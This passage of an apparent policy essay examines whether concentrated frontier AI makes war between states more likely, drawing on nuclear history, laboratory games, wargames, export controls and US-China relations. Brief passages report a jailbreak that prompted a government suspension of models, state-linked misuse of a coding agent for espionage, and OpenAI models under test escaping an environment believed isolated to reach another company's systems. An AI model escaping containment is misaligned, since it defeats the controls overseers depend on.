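| Civilian use | Narrow | Very wide | Very wide |
| Length of the lead | Four years | Decades | Months, for the best models |
| Main effect | Destroys | Mostly produces | Mostly produces |

**Visibility.** Nuclear programmes need distinctive plants, yet in 1949 the CIA was four years off about the date of the first Soviet bomb, and American bombers later missed Iraqi nuclear sites that US intelligence hadn't found. Advances in AI can be even harder to see. The RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* expects rivals to watch one another with "an intensity verging on paranoia". But if China can get past American security, as IAPS expects, it might know more about the American AI programme than the United States knew about the Soviet nuclear one. If what it learned was alarming, an attack could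 become more likely.

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design for the atomic bomb, but the Soviets still took four years to build one. Someone who stole an AI model's files would have the finished product. They would still need chips to run many copies of it, so compute is the closest equivalent in AI to uranium.

A lead could spread sooner when private companies own the technology. British shipyards built warships for foreign navies, including the Japanese flagship in the war with Russia of 1904–05, whereas no company could have sold nuclear bombs in 1946. The effect of private ownership on rivals' fears is uncertain. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research finding that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo system beat the best human players at the board game Go. But Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders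 might doubt Washington's ability to control AGI that a private laboratory had built.

**Civilian use.** A civilian purpose did not protect two nuclear sites from attack. Israel bombed Osiraq even though it was officially a civilian reactor under international safeguards, and Iraq bombed Iran's Bushehr plant while a West German company was helping to build it to produce electricity. Civilian use may protect AI sites better, because a rival may depend on their services, whereas Israel did not depend on Osiraq.

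The current American lead over China in models is about six months, compared with about four years for the American nuclear monopoly. That would leave very little time to use the lead unless automated research greatly sped up progress. The bomb was usable as soon as it existed, but British industry took decades to change the balance of power. AI could act quickly if its main effects came through cyberweapons, or slowly if they came through factories.

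A nuclear bomb benefits a country only if others fear it, but a productive technology can make a country rich without threatening anyone. Coming second in a productive technology is also less frightening. Germany and the United States both prospered with machines that British inventors had developed. This resembles the race in which the loser still gets 0.7, and it suggests that governments will be calmer about AI if they see it mainly as a source of wealth.

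The nuclear record also lacks a close precedent for the American–Chinese case. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and no state has successfully bombed the nuclear facilities of a country that already had them. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's in 1969, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel's in 1991 but missed. Other strategic targets in a nuclear-armed country have been hit without nuclear retaliation. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia to destroy bombers at their bases, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries were already at war, so the attack is a poor guide to what the United States or China might risk in peacetime.

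### What a few cases can establish

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of articles that compare AI with nuclear technology, finds that the comparison can be useful even if the two are not alike. Some writers draw warnings from it. Others cite radical early plans for controlling nuclear energy to argue that governments should at least discuss an international monopoly over key AI resources. Using the comparison to make forecasts would require the two technologies to be much more alike.

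A historical case can show that an outcome is possible or that a mechanism has operated. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and did not attack the Soviet Union, which was about to end that monopoly, so preventive war is not inevitable. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor because Israeli leaders feared what Iraq would later do with a nuclear bomb, so fear of a rival's future power, as described in the theory of preventive attack, has led one government to attack another at least once.

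Neither case shows how often such things happen. If states with a monopoly of this kind started a preventive war 80 per cent of the time, there would still be a one in five chance that the only case so far would end without one. According to the review, Zaidi and Dafoe raised this problem of a single case, along with possible biases in the historical record.

The list of nine nuclear programmes is a biased sample because it includes only programmes that somebody attacked or considered attacking. If another 15 countries had programmes that nobody considered attacking, the share attacked would fall from one in three to one in eight. Governments also tend to hide plans they have abandoned, so there may have been many more close calls than the list includes.

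Famous leads are an even more biased sample. Suppose there have been 100 large technological leads, and ten of them ended in a war or a serious crisis. If historians write about all ten but only nine of the 90 that faded quietly, more than half of the leads in the history books will have ended badly. For example, France launched the first ocean-going armoured warship in 1859, and Britain had a better one in service within two years. Few people other than naval historians remember the French lead, because little came of it. The same bias makes leads look more powerful than they usually are. A fairer study would select leads by their initial size before looking at how each one ended.

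## Games, experiments and expert estimates

Experimenters can avoid the historical record's bias towards famous leads, because they can create a shift in power, choose at random who faces it and repeat it hundreds of times. The drawback is that the people playing the states are usually students dividing a few dollars.

### Shifting power in the laboratory

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a two-player game. In each round, player A proposes how to divide one point, worth a dollar, and player B accepts or rejects the offer. If B rejects it, the computer runs a lottery. The winner gets the whole point in that round and every later one, and each player pays 0.2 points for the fight. Both players know that A's chance of winning is 30 per cent in the first round and 70 per cent from the second round on.

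Tingley varied how long the game was likely to last. In the shorter version, each round had a 30 per cent chance of being followed by another, so games averaged 1.4 rounds. In the longer version, the chance was 70 per cent and games averaged 3.3 rounds. Power shifted by the same amount in both, but in the longer game B could expect to spend more time as the weaker player.

In the longer game, B expects 2.13 points from fighting at once. The best A can do for B is to give up the whole first point, after which B can expect only 0.56 from the later rounds, or 1.56 in total. B should therefore reject every offer. In the shorter game, fighting is worth only 0.80, and B should accept any offer above about 0.73. If δ is the chance of another round, p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is B's cost of fighting, B should fight whatever A offers if

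δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Each version had 36 players, who played a series of anonymous opponents and then repeated the series. In the second half, when players had some practice, B rejected 63 per cent of first-round offers in the longer game and 51 per cent in the shorter one. The difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than the model implies, and it could be due to chance (p = 0.08, one-sided test).

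The difference was small partly because A often offered too little. In the shorter game A offered 0.63 on average, below the minimum B should have accepted, so B was right to reject many of the offers. When A offered 0.7 or more, B rejected 61 per cent of offers in the longer game and 35 per cent in the shorter one. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is the experiment's best evidence that people fight to avoid a weaker future.

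Power shifted in both versions, so Tingley's results cannot show how often the players would have fought without a shift. Kai Quek, another political scientist, isolated the commitment problem in laboratory experiments published in 2017 and found that it sharply increased conflict.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, studied a different reason to fight. Their two players are equally strong and will stay so unless they fight. They compete for 100 points a round, and each spends 30 points a round to maintain its position, as a state pays for an army. If both split the prize, each gets 50 − 30 = 20 points a round for as long as the game lasts. If either fights, the fight destroys 30 points and the computer picks a winner at random. The winner gets all 100 points in every later round and no longer spends points on defence, while the loser gets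 nothing.

In a one-round game, fighting brings each player 5 points on average and splitting brings 20. With a 75 per cent chance of another round, fighting brings 155 and splitting brings 80. This difference strongly affected how the 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played.

| Experiment | Average number of rounds | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Tingley, shorter game | 1.4 | 51% |
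| Tingley, longer game | 3.3 | 63% |
| McBride and Skaperdas, one round only | 1 | 27% |
| McBride and Skaperdas, 50% chance of another round | 2 | 63% |
| McBride and Skaperdas, 75% chance of another round | 4 | 66% |

Either player could start a fight alone, so pairs fought more often than the last three rows suggest. About half the pairs fought in the one-round game, 87 per cent in the middle version and 92 per cent in the longest.

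This result casts some doubt on the view that equal power keeps the peace. The players had equal power and full information, and they could have settled, but most chose to fight because a single victory would end the competition for good. A government might think the same way if it believed that the first country to build superintelligence would never face a rival again. But the experiment didn't test unequal players, so it doesn't show that they would have fought less.

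Fighting also destroyed few points. In the longest game it would stop being worthwhile if it destroyed more than 180 points, almost two rounds' worth of the prize, and a nuclear war could easily be worse than that. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, objects that the destruction in such models doesn't depend on how heavily armed the two sides are. In its own model, the damage grows with their arms, and cooperation becomes more likely.

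### From students to governments

In the one-round game, players chose to fight 27 per cent of the time, although splitting paid four times as much on average. Some were probably confused, bored or fond of gambling. That affects every version of the game, so the differences between versions are more informative than the level of conflict in any one version, which cannot be read as a probability of war.

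Tingley leaves open whether results from students apply to political leaders. His students were mostly liberal, and earlier research found that conservatives are more likely to support preventive action, so a different group might have fought more often. But he sees no reason why the length of the game would have the opposite effect on other people. That seems reasonable, since the incentive doesn't depend on being a student.

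A harder problem is that the overall difference between the games appeared only after practice. In the first half of Tingley's sessions, B rejected 54 per cent of offers in the longer game and 55 per cent in the shorter one. The players could also see A's exact chance of winning on the screen. A government facing a sudden shift in AI power would have no practice rounds and would have to guess the odds.

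Governments do have staff who can work through the problem for them. Tingley tried to test whether training in game theory helps by running the longer game with a game theory class. Some students played before a lecture on repeated games and others played after it. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an offer, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −5 to 25, so the lecture may have had no effect.

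The experiments differ most from real crises in their stakes. Tingley's players earned about $17 or $24, depending on the version, and rejecting an offer put no lives at risk. A leader considering bombing a data centre must consider retaliation, allies and the next election. These experiments make it more credible that a coming loss of power tempts people to fight early, but they don't show how often a government would resist the temptation.

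### Games about AI rivalry

Policy games give up some of this control for a more realistic setting. Players, often officials or specialists, act as a government or a company and respond to events as a story unfolds. In Intelligence Rising, one of the best-known games, four teams typically play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that the companies usually end up racing each other, and that they tell governments they care about safety but often neglect it in private.

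In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers also observed that every team tries to gather researchers, compute and data, and that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI down without stopping it and make the situation less stable. If real governments behaved this way, cutting off a rival's chips might delay its progress but lead to a more dangerous confrontation.

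The military attacks suggest that people put in a losing position will consider preventive force and sometimes choose it, but they can't be used to estimate how likely that is. The developers' conclusions rest on what the people running the games noticed, and players may attack more readily when they know the war is only a game. If the designers have also decided that transformative AI gives its owner lasting dominance, the losing team has a good reason to attack, so an attack partly reflects that assumption.

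RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents Breakwater, a game about preventive attacks on a rival's AI industry, by cyberattack, military force or other means outside normal peacetime policy. RAND designed the game to learn when competitors would launch such attacks, what would make the rivalry more or less stable, and how beliefs about the pace of AI would change the risks players would take.

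If the theory of preventive attack is right, a team that expects its rival to jump ahead next year should be much more willing to attack than one that expects the same change over eight years. RAND describes its findings from early plays as "initial observations and hypotheses", which is about as much as those plays can support. They can reveal a trigger that theorists overlooked, but showing which triggers matter most would take many more games.

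RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game with a broader subject, the effect of AGI on relations between states. Players act as national leaders who must bring AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. This is useful because a real government would face such problems at the same time as the AI race. A leader worried about mass unemployment might want to avoid a foreign crisis, or might welcome one as a distraction.

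Other games focus on how officials respond after an attack. Researchers ran seven two-hour games for RAND's *Infinite Potential* between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials among the players. In the scenario, China used public anger about AI, including its effect on jobs, to stir unrest in the United States, and the campaign escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible, because protest, foreign influence and sabotage were hard to tell apart.

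That finding matters for MAIM, which is supposed to work even when nobody can trace the sabotage. A government that can't identify the saboteur might blame a foreign rival for something its own citizens did, and where there is domestic opposition to AI, that risk could be substantial. The games don't measure how likely China is to run such a campaign, because RAND wrote it into the scenario.

### The missing test

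None of these games has the stated aim of testing what happens when only the concentration of AI changes. A RAND report with eight scenarios comes closer, because it compares centralised with decentralised development of AGI. But the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and changed other assumptions too. They also asked which outcomes would favour the United States, and those outcomes would not necessarily make war less likely.

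A laboratory version would be easy to build from Tingley's game. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of another round and fighting costs 0.2, as in his longer version. The experimenter could run it with four patterns of power:

| A's chance of winning | What B should do in the first round |
|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | Accept a reasonable offer |
| 0.9 throughout | Accept a reasonable offer |
| 0.5, then 0.9 | Fight |
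| 0.1, then 0.5 | Fight |

Those predictions come from his formula, and they match the view that the rate of change matters more than the level. People should fight less at a steady 0.9 than at a steady 0.5 if concentration restrains them, and more if it provokes them. The experimenter could also test Powell's argument by giving each player a share of the prize at the start and seeing whether players fight more when the shares don't match their power.

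A policy game would need two versions of the same scenario. In one, the United States might have 80 per cent of the two countries' combined compute and China 20 per cent. In the other, they would have equal shares. Both versions would need the same total compute, nuclear forces, intelligence reports and forecasts of how the shares will change. The organisers would assign teams to a version at random and count how many games in each version include an attack.

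If teams attacked in 20 per cent of games in one version and 40 per cent in the other, the organisers would need about 80 games of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports that it has already run hundreds of simulations, so 160 games is feasible. Finding enough officials might be the main difficulty, but students or other volunteers could play most of the games, with a smaller group of officials playing the rest to check whether they behave differently from the volunteers.

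### What experts expect

Some researchers estimate the probabilities directly instead of using a game. For example, nonplus put the chance that fewer than 25 people will control humanity's future at about 23 per cent, in an estimate published through Forethought's newsletter in November 2026. More than half of this risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who allies with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 of the 23 percentage points.

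The 23 per cent estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI obeying its controllers. Someone who gives the first condition a 60 per cent chance, and the second a 50 per cent chance if the first is met, should put the probability of this outcome occurring with both conditions met at 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 7 per cent. Quoting the 23 per cent figure without its conditions would therefore be misleading.

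The 23 per cent combines nonplus's direct guesses with the output of a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed guesses by the same person. Breaking a route into steps can expose an overlooked obstacle, but it adds no independent evidence, and small changes in the inputs can compound. A route with four steps has about a 6 per cent chance if each step has a 50 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened. If each step has a 60 per cent chance instead, the total roughly doubles to 13 per cent. Few people can tell a 50 per cent chance from a 60 per cent chance by intuition, and nonplus gives wide ranges.

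I think the estimate is useful for identifying the routes to control of the future, but I'd put much less weight on the total. The risk it measures is also different from the risk of war. A small group could take control without any fighting between states, and two countries could fight a terrible war over AI that leaves nobody in control. The route in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies is the most relevant to war, because that kind of shift in power might lead the democracies to attack first.

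A larger group of experts, chosen to represent the field, would reduce the dependence on one person's intuitions. Perry World House and RAND commissioned the papers in Kreps and colleagues' collection from specialists in AI, international relations and national security. The collection is useful for finding arguments, but the number of contributors who hold a view doesn't show how common that view is among experts.

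Researchers surveying experts should ask each one for two probabilities of war, one if a single state has most of the frontier AI and one if several states have similar amounts, with the same technology in both cases. Comparing the two would help separate the effect of concentration from AI's other effects on war.

Researchers who survey experts should publish the individual answers as well as the average. Suppose every expert puts the yearly risk of major war at 2 per cent when AI is evenly spread. Half think concentration would cut the risk to 1 per cent, and half think it would raise it to 3 per cent. The average is 2 per cent either way, so readers who saw only the average would conclude that experts expect concentration to make no difference, when all of them expect it to change the risk.

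## Observation: how states use and resist dependence on AI

Governments have been reacting to concentrated AI since at least October 2022, when the United States began to restrict China's supply of advanced chips. Researchers can therefore observe their behavior, whereas experts who answer a survey have to imagine it. But observation can't show what would have happened if the chips had been divided differently.

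### How a hub becomes a weapon

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how a state can turn other countries' dependence into power. They describe the world economy as a network of banks, companies and computers, joined by flows of money, goods and information. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections. For example, a bank joins SWIFT, the messaging service for international transfers, because the banks it deals with already use it. As a result, most traffic passes through a few hubs, and leaving a hub is hard unless many others leave at the same time.

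A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub to cooperate. In finance, the United States and its allies could do both as long as they agreed. On the internet, the American government could collect data from its technology companies, but in 2019 it had no legal means of making them cut other countries off.

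Frontier AI offers the same two abilities. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a preprint on export controls for frontier models, describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations in 2025. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the hackers were using its commercial service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own chips, no American company would have had records to examine.

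A hub gives its owner leverage only if its users have no alternative. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly. Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, by his figures, and China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Farrell and Newman point out that oil is different because it has many sellers.

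When a state uses a hub it controls as a weapon, it also gives other states a reason to stop relying on that hub. After Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, Beijing reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. Building a domestic alternative is like buying insurance. Suppose a country pays $100 million a year for foreign AI services, its own would cost $130 million a year, and a year without any would cost it $1 billion. Building its own is worth the extra $30 million if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 3 per cent. A government that put the chance at 1 per cent could easily raise its estimate to 5 per cent after seeing a supplier cut off someone else.

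### Chips against rare earths

The US export controls of October 2022 covered advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes them to a fear in Washington that China would misuse AI or reach AGI first. The US and China have since responded to each other's measures several times.

| Date | Action | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Nvidia designs slower chips for China; Beijing steps up support for its own chipmakers |
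| December 2024 | US adds high-bandwidth memory to the controls | China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US the next day |
| April 2025 | US sharply raises tariffs | China requires export licences for seven rare earths |
| September 2025 | US extends its trade blacklist to subsidiaries | China announces much wider rare-earth controls; both sides then suspend their new measures for a year |
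| December 2025 | US agrees to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue | Beijing discourages its companies from buying it |

The chip controls were mainly an attempt to weaken China. In 2022 Washington did not offer to lift them in exchange for a policy change, so it is hard to say whether dependence on American chips made China give way. China kept building AI with the chips it had, bought or smuggled more, and retaliated where it had a near monopoly of its own.

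Dependence seems to have restrained the United States more clearly. It leads in AI compute but relies on China for rare earths. After China began requiring licences for rare-earth exports in April 2025, some Western car factories stopped work for lack of magnets, and within weeks American officials were negotiating to restore supplies. Washington also blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, that April and reversed the decision in July. But China introduced the licences in response to a tariff, so this part of the dispute might have happened even if neither country had any frontier AI.

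Two states that can cut each other off may both hold back, as the United States and China did when they suspended their measures in late 2025. But a chokepoint loses its value once the other side finds a substitute, so its owner has a reason to use it early. China's leverage could last well into the 2030s because new rare-earth mines take so long to open, while American leverage over chips may fade on a different schedule. The commitment problem applies to trade restrictions as it does to attacks, because whichever side expects to lose its leverage first has more reason to act now.

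The H200 episode suggests that restoring supply does not restore the old dependence. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out that the H200 was better than the Chinese chips available to China's laboratories, yet Beijing discouraged purchases to force demand towards domestic chips. The paper concludes that China cannot be in an all-out sprint to AGI, because it would then take the better chip. That is plausible, but a country trying to win a long race might also refuse a chip that its rival could withdraw again next year.

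Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that denial may have sped up Chinese self-reliance. They note that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures measure popularity, and cheap open models might have become popular without any controls. China also set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. Brookings reports that China is now trying to localise nearly every major part of the chip supply chain, and links this to the American controls. The controls probably strengthened an existing policy, but nobody can measure by how much without knowing what China would have done otherwise.

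A narrower gap between the two countries' models also does not prove that the controls failed, since the gap might have closed faster without them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the more careful argument that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It recommends keeping export controls but adding other layers of control, including over access to models as they run.

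Chinese companies could also get around the chip controls by renting chips in Malaysia that they could not buy, because American export law governed the shipment of a chip but not, in general, its use from abroad. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring such remote access under export controls, and Miller has reported the sharp restriction on overseas data centres mentioned earlier. Ending the rentals reduces the compute that China can use, but it also gives up leverage, because Washington could have threatened to switch off a rented data centre in a crisis and has no such power over Huawei chips in Shenzhen.

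### Switching off a model

On 12 June 2026 the United States applied export controls to finished models when the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the more specialised Mythos 5. A government rather than a company made the decision to restrict them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an American official who confirmed that the department sent the order, and Fortune (2026) also attributes it to the department.

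According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from Fable and Mythos, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners and the company's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos, and that Fable returned to foreign users on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

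The reasons for the order are less certain, because the government has not published the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. If so, the order was partly about competition with China, though it affected French banks and Japanese engineers just as much.

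Just Security, a law and policy forum, explains that the Commerce Department often imposes licence requirements by private letter, but had never issued one this broad. The order also filled the gap that Farrell and Newman had found in 2019, because the government now had, and was willing to use, a legal instrument for making an American online service cut off the rest of the world.

The United States had tried a more orderly way of restricting access before. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration placed the parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control and divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and the rest faced caps on imported compute. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Governments in the middle tier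 at least knew what limits they faced, whereas the June 2026 restrictions had no published criteria and at first no exceptions for allies.

The order demanded nothing from France or Japan, so it doesn't show whether a dependent state would make concessions to keep its access. Woodward and Rogoyski expect such bargaining to follow, because a government that can restore access selectively can ask for something in return, such as limits on cooperation with China.

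Suppliers reacted within days. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June and advertised it as free of borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model "without the risk of export controls". They see all three as responses to the order. The advertising may well have been, but large models take longer than a few days to train, so work on them must have begun before the order. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. CEPA, a Washington think tank, published the view that European and Asian customers were now looking for less erratic suppliers. Fable was available again within three weeks, but it will take much longer to see how many customers leave.

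How much a country loses when it is cut off from frontier AI depends on how good the substitute is. For ordinary office work, a good open-weight model may be nearly as useful. The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 found a much larger gap in hacking. On 41 tests of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. In a simulated company network with 32 steps to full control, Kimi got to step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from them than these scores suggest.

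Defenders want the same abilities to find and repair flaws first, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. They concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A country that lost Fable for nineteen days was therefore inconvenienced but could still mostly defend itself. A longer cut-off would matter more if attackers kept their access through stolen accounts while defenders obeyed the rules.

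### What middle powers do about it

Middle powers (states with economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI) have mainly responded by building their own systems, pooling resources or aligning with a superpower. Many do more than one of these.

Sovereign AI programmes are the most common response to dependence on AI. According to CNAS, governments announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Funding is far more concentrated than the projects are, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed money. More than three-fifths of the projects name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.

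A group led by SK Telecom trained South Korea's A.X K1 model from scratch in about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the project used roughly a thousandth as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The model can serve Korean companies and ministries if foreign suppliers cut them off, but it can't give South Korea anything like a leading developer's research capacity.

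Since CNAS first published the index in April 2026, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent. The Fable order probably doesn't explain this rise, because the data stop in June and governments plan such projects months or years ahead. Concern about dependence was clearly growing before Washington's order demonstrated the risk.

States can afford larger projects by pooling resources. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion and plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has about 550,000. Five finished gigafactories would have slightly fewer processors in total, and Europe would still import the chips. The joint frontier project that Abecassis and colleagues propose would go further, but its members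 would have to agree on who may use the resulting AI and who can stop the others from using it.

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of alignment. It agreed with the United States on a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus, and in return accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. In this case dependence restrained the weaker side, or at least moved it towards one superpower. The Emirates got chips that few other countries could obtain in such numbers, so it may have considered the limits worth accepting.

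Britain also relies on alignment. As a fallback, its government is buying enough computing capacity to run and test models at home, but not enough to match the leaders. Its largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI, draws about five megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski think limited capacity of this kind is the right choice for most countries. They estimate that running models domestically for the government and essential services would cost from tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, whereas frontier training costs billions and gets more expensive every year.

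A state that falls back on open-weight models still depends on others. China could stop publishing its best models, and in July 2026 American technology companies lobbied against reported plans in Washington to restrict the use of Chinese ones. Neither government could take back copies already downloaded, but running them takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators working together for its Kimi K3 model.

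Even a supplier's allies may build their own version of what it provides. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe then paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Galileo was expensive, but it threatened nobody. If middle powers respond to AI dependence in the same way, the provocation view will be right that concentration drives others to catch up, but wrong that this must be dangerous.

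Aligning with one bloc could be the riskier response to dependence. Chatham House describes Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, as a coalition based more on shared interests than on shared values. If membership came to require cutting ties with China, fewer countries would be on good terms with both sides. By Deutsch and Singer's reasoning, and on Wayman's twentieth-century evidence, that would make war more likely. But countries that join for access to chips can leave when someone else offers better ones, so the blocs may stay looser than a military alliance.

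### Taiwan

Taiwan's chip factories could protect the island or make it a target. The argument for protection, often called the "silicon shield", is that China and the United States both need the chips, so an attack would hurt China and give the United States a strong reason to intervene. In terms of the bargaining model, the factories make war more damaging for both sides.

The United States bars China from buying the best AI chips made in Taiwan, so China would lose less of that supply in a war than it would have in 2021. It still needs large numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and factory equipment, which fits Epoch AI's finding that China is more exposed to semiconductor shocks than the United States. Taiwan's chip industry probably still helps deter a Chinese attack, but less than it did in 2021.

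Taiwan's chip factories also support America's lead in AI compute. If the Chinese government expected this lead to become decisive, it could blockade Taiwan to stop the flow of new chips, which might look easier than attacking hundreds of data centres in the United States. China might gain a lot by denying America the factories' output, even though it would gain little by capturing the factories, which need foreign machines, parts and chemicals to keep running. The danger of a blockade would be greatest if America's AI lead were growing quickly while America still depended on Taiwan for chips. TSMC's new factories in Arizona reduce this dependence, but they may also reduce America's reason to defend Taiwan.

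China's conduct toward Taiwan doesn't yet suggest that chips are its motive. Its claim to the island dates from 1949, long before Taiwan had a chip industry. China held some of its largest exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, two months before the chip controls, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited. Later exercises also followed political events, such as the inauguration of a new Taiwanese president in May 2024. There would be more reason to worry about AI's role if exercises began to follow new chip restrictions or the release of much stronger American models.

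### Data centres under fire

Armed forces have attacked data centres. Microsoft reported that Russia aimed a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data centre early in its 2022 invasion. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain.

These attacks show that data centres are vulnerable and that a country at war may treat them as targets. They are not examples of MAIM, because both wars had begun for other reasons and neither attacker was trying to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence. They do complicate the bargain made by Gulf states, which get better access to chips by hosting American data centres but also take on an attractive target within range of enemies they share with the United States.

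### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also tried to manage their rivalry through talks. They held one official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Progress then slowed. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* recounts that official talks centred on chip controls while exchanges between researchers and think tanks continued. Drawing on first-hand experience of some of those exchanges, it reports that the two sides mean different things by "AI safety". Chinese participants mostly raised immediate concerns, such as American chip restrictions and the rules for registering models.

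On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The Express Tribune reported that China's statement a day later used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". As of early October, no exchange had yet taken place by which to judge the dialogue.

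An incident channel between the United States and China could be useful even if they agree on little else. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of what the company believed was an isolated environment and reached the systems of another American company, Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing would have needed to find out quickly whether the American government was behind it. A telephone line can give investigators time to look for evidence, though it can't prove that an attack was an accident.

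Limits on AI development would be much harder to agree on. Chatham House argues that China can't accept inspections that reveal its model parameters and training methods to outsiders, and that the United States sees no reason to restrict its own industry. Tech Policy Press had called the planned dialogue an "off-ramp" from an escalating contest over models. For the dialogue to serve that purpose, the governments would have to discuss the restrictions they impose on each other as well as the accidents they both fear.

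### Four years without a war

The United States and China have not fought since the chip controls began four years ago, but this is very weak evidence about whether the controls are dangerous. The chance of four peaceful years would be 96 per cent if the yearly risk of war were 1 per cent, and 89 per cent if the controls had raised that risk to 3 per cent. Someone who thought these two cases equally likely in 2022 should now put the chance that the controls raised the risk at 48 per cent.

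Reactions short of war are easier to observe than war because they happen often and leave dated records, such as budgets and customs data, but their causes are hard to separate. Tariffs, Taiwan and the rivalry between the United States and China would give both governments reasons to restrict trade even if AI were evenly spread. Researchers could learn more by comparing countries that depend on the same supplier to different degrees. If countries invest in sovereign AI because they fear a cut-off, their spending on it should have risen fastest after June 2026 in those that relied most on American models and had no open-weight system ready to replace them.

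## Observation: company power and agreement among a few

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but its leading developers are only a few months apart from one another. A country with such a large lead could slow down and still stay ahead. One of its companies can't easily slow down alone, because another American company would probably overtake it. One country can therefore hold most of the world's frontier AI while its companies race each other. How fast they race depends on what they agree among themselves and what their government requires.

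### Governments and the companies they depend on

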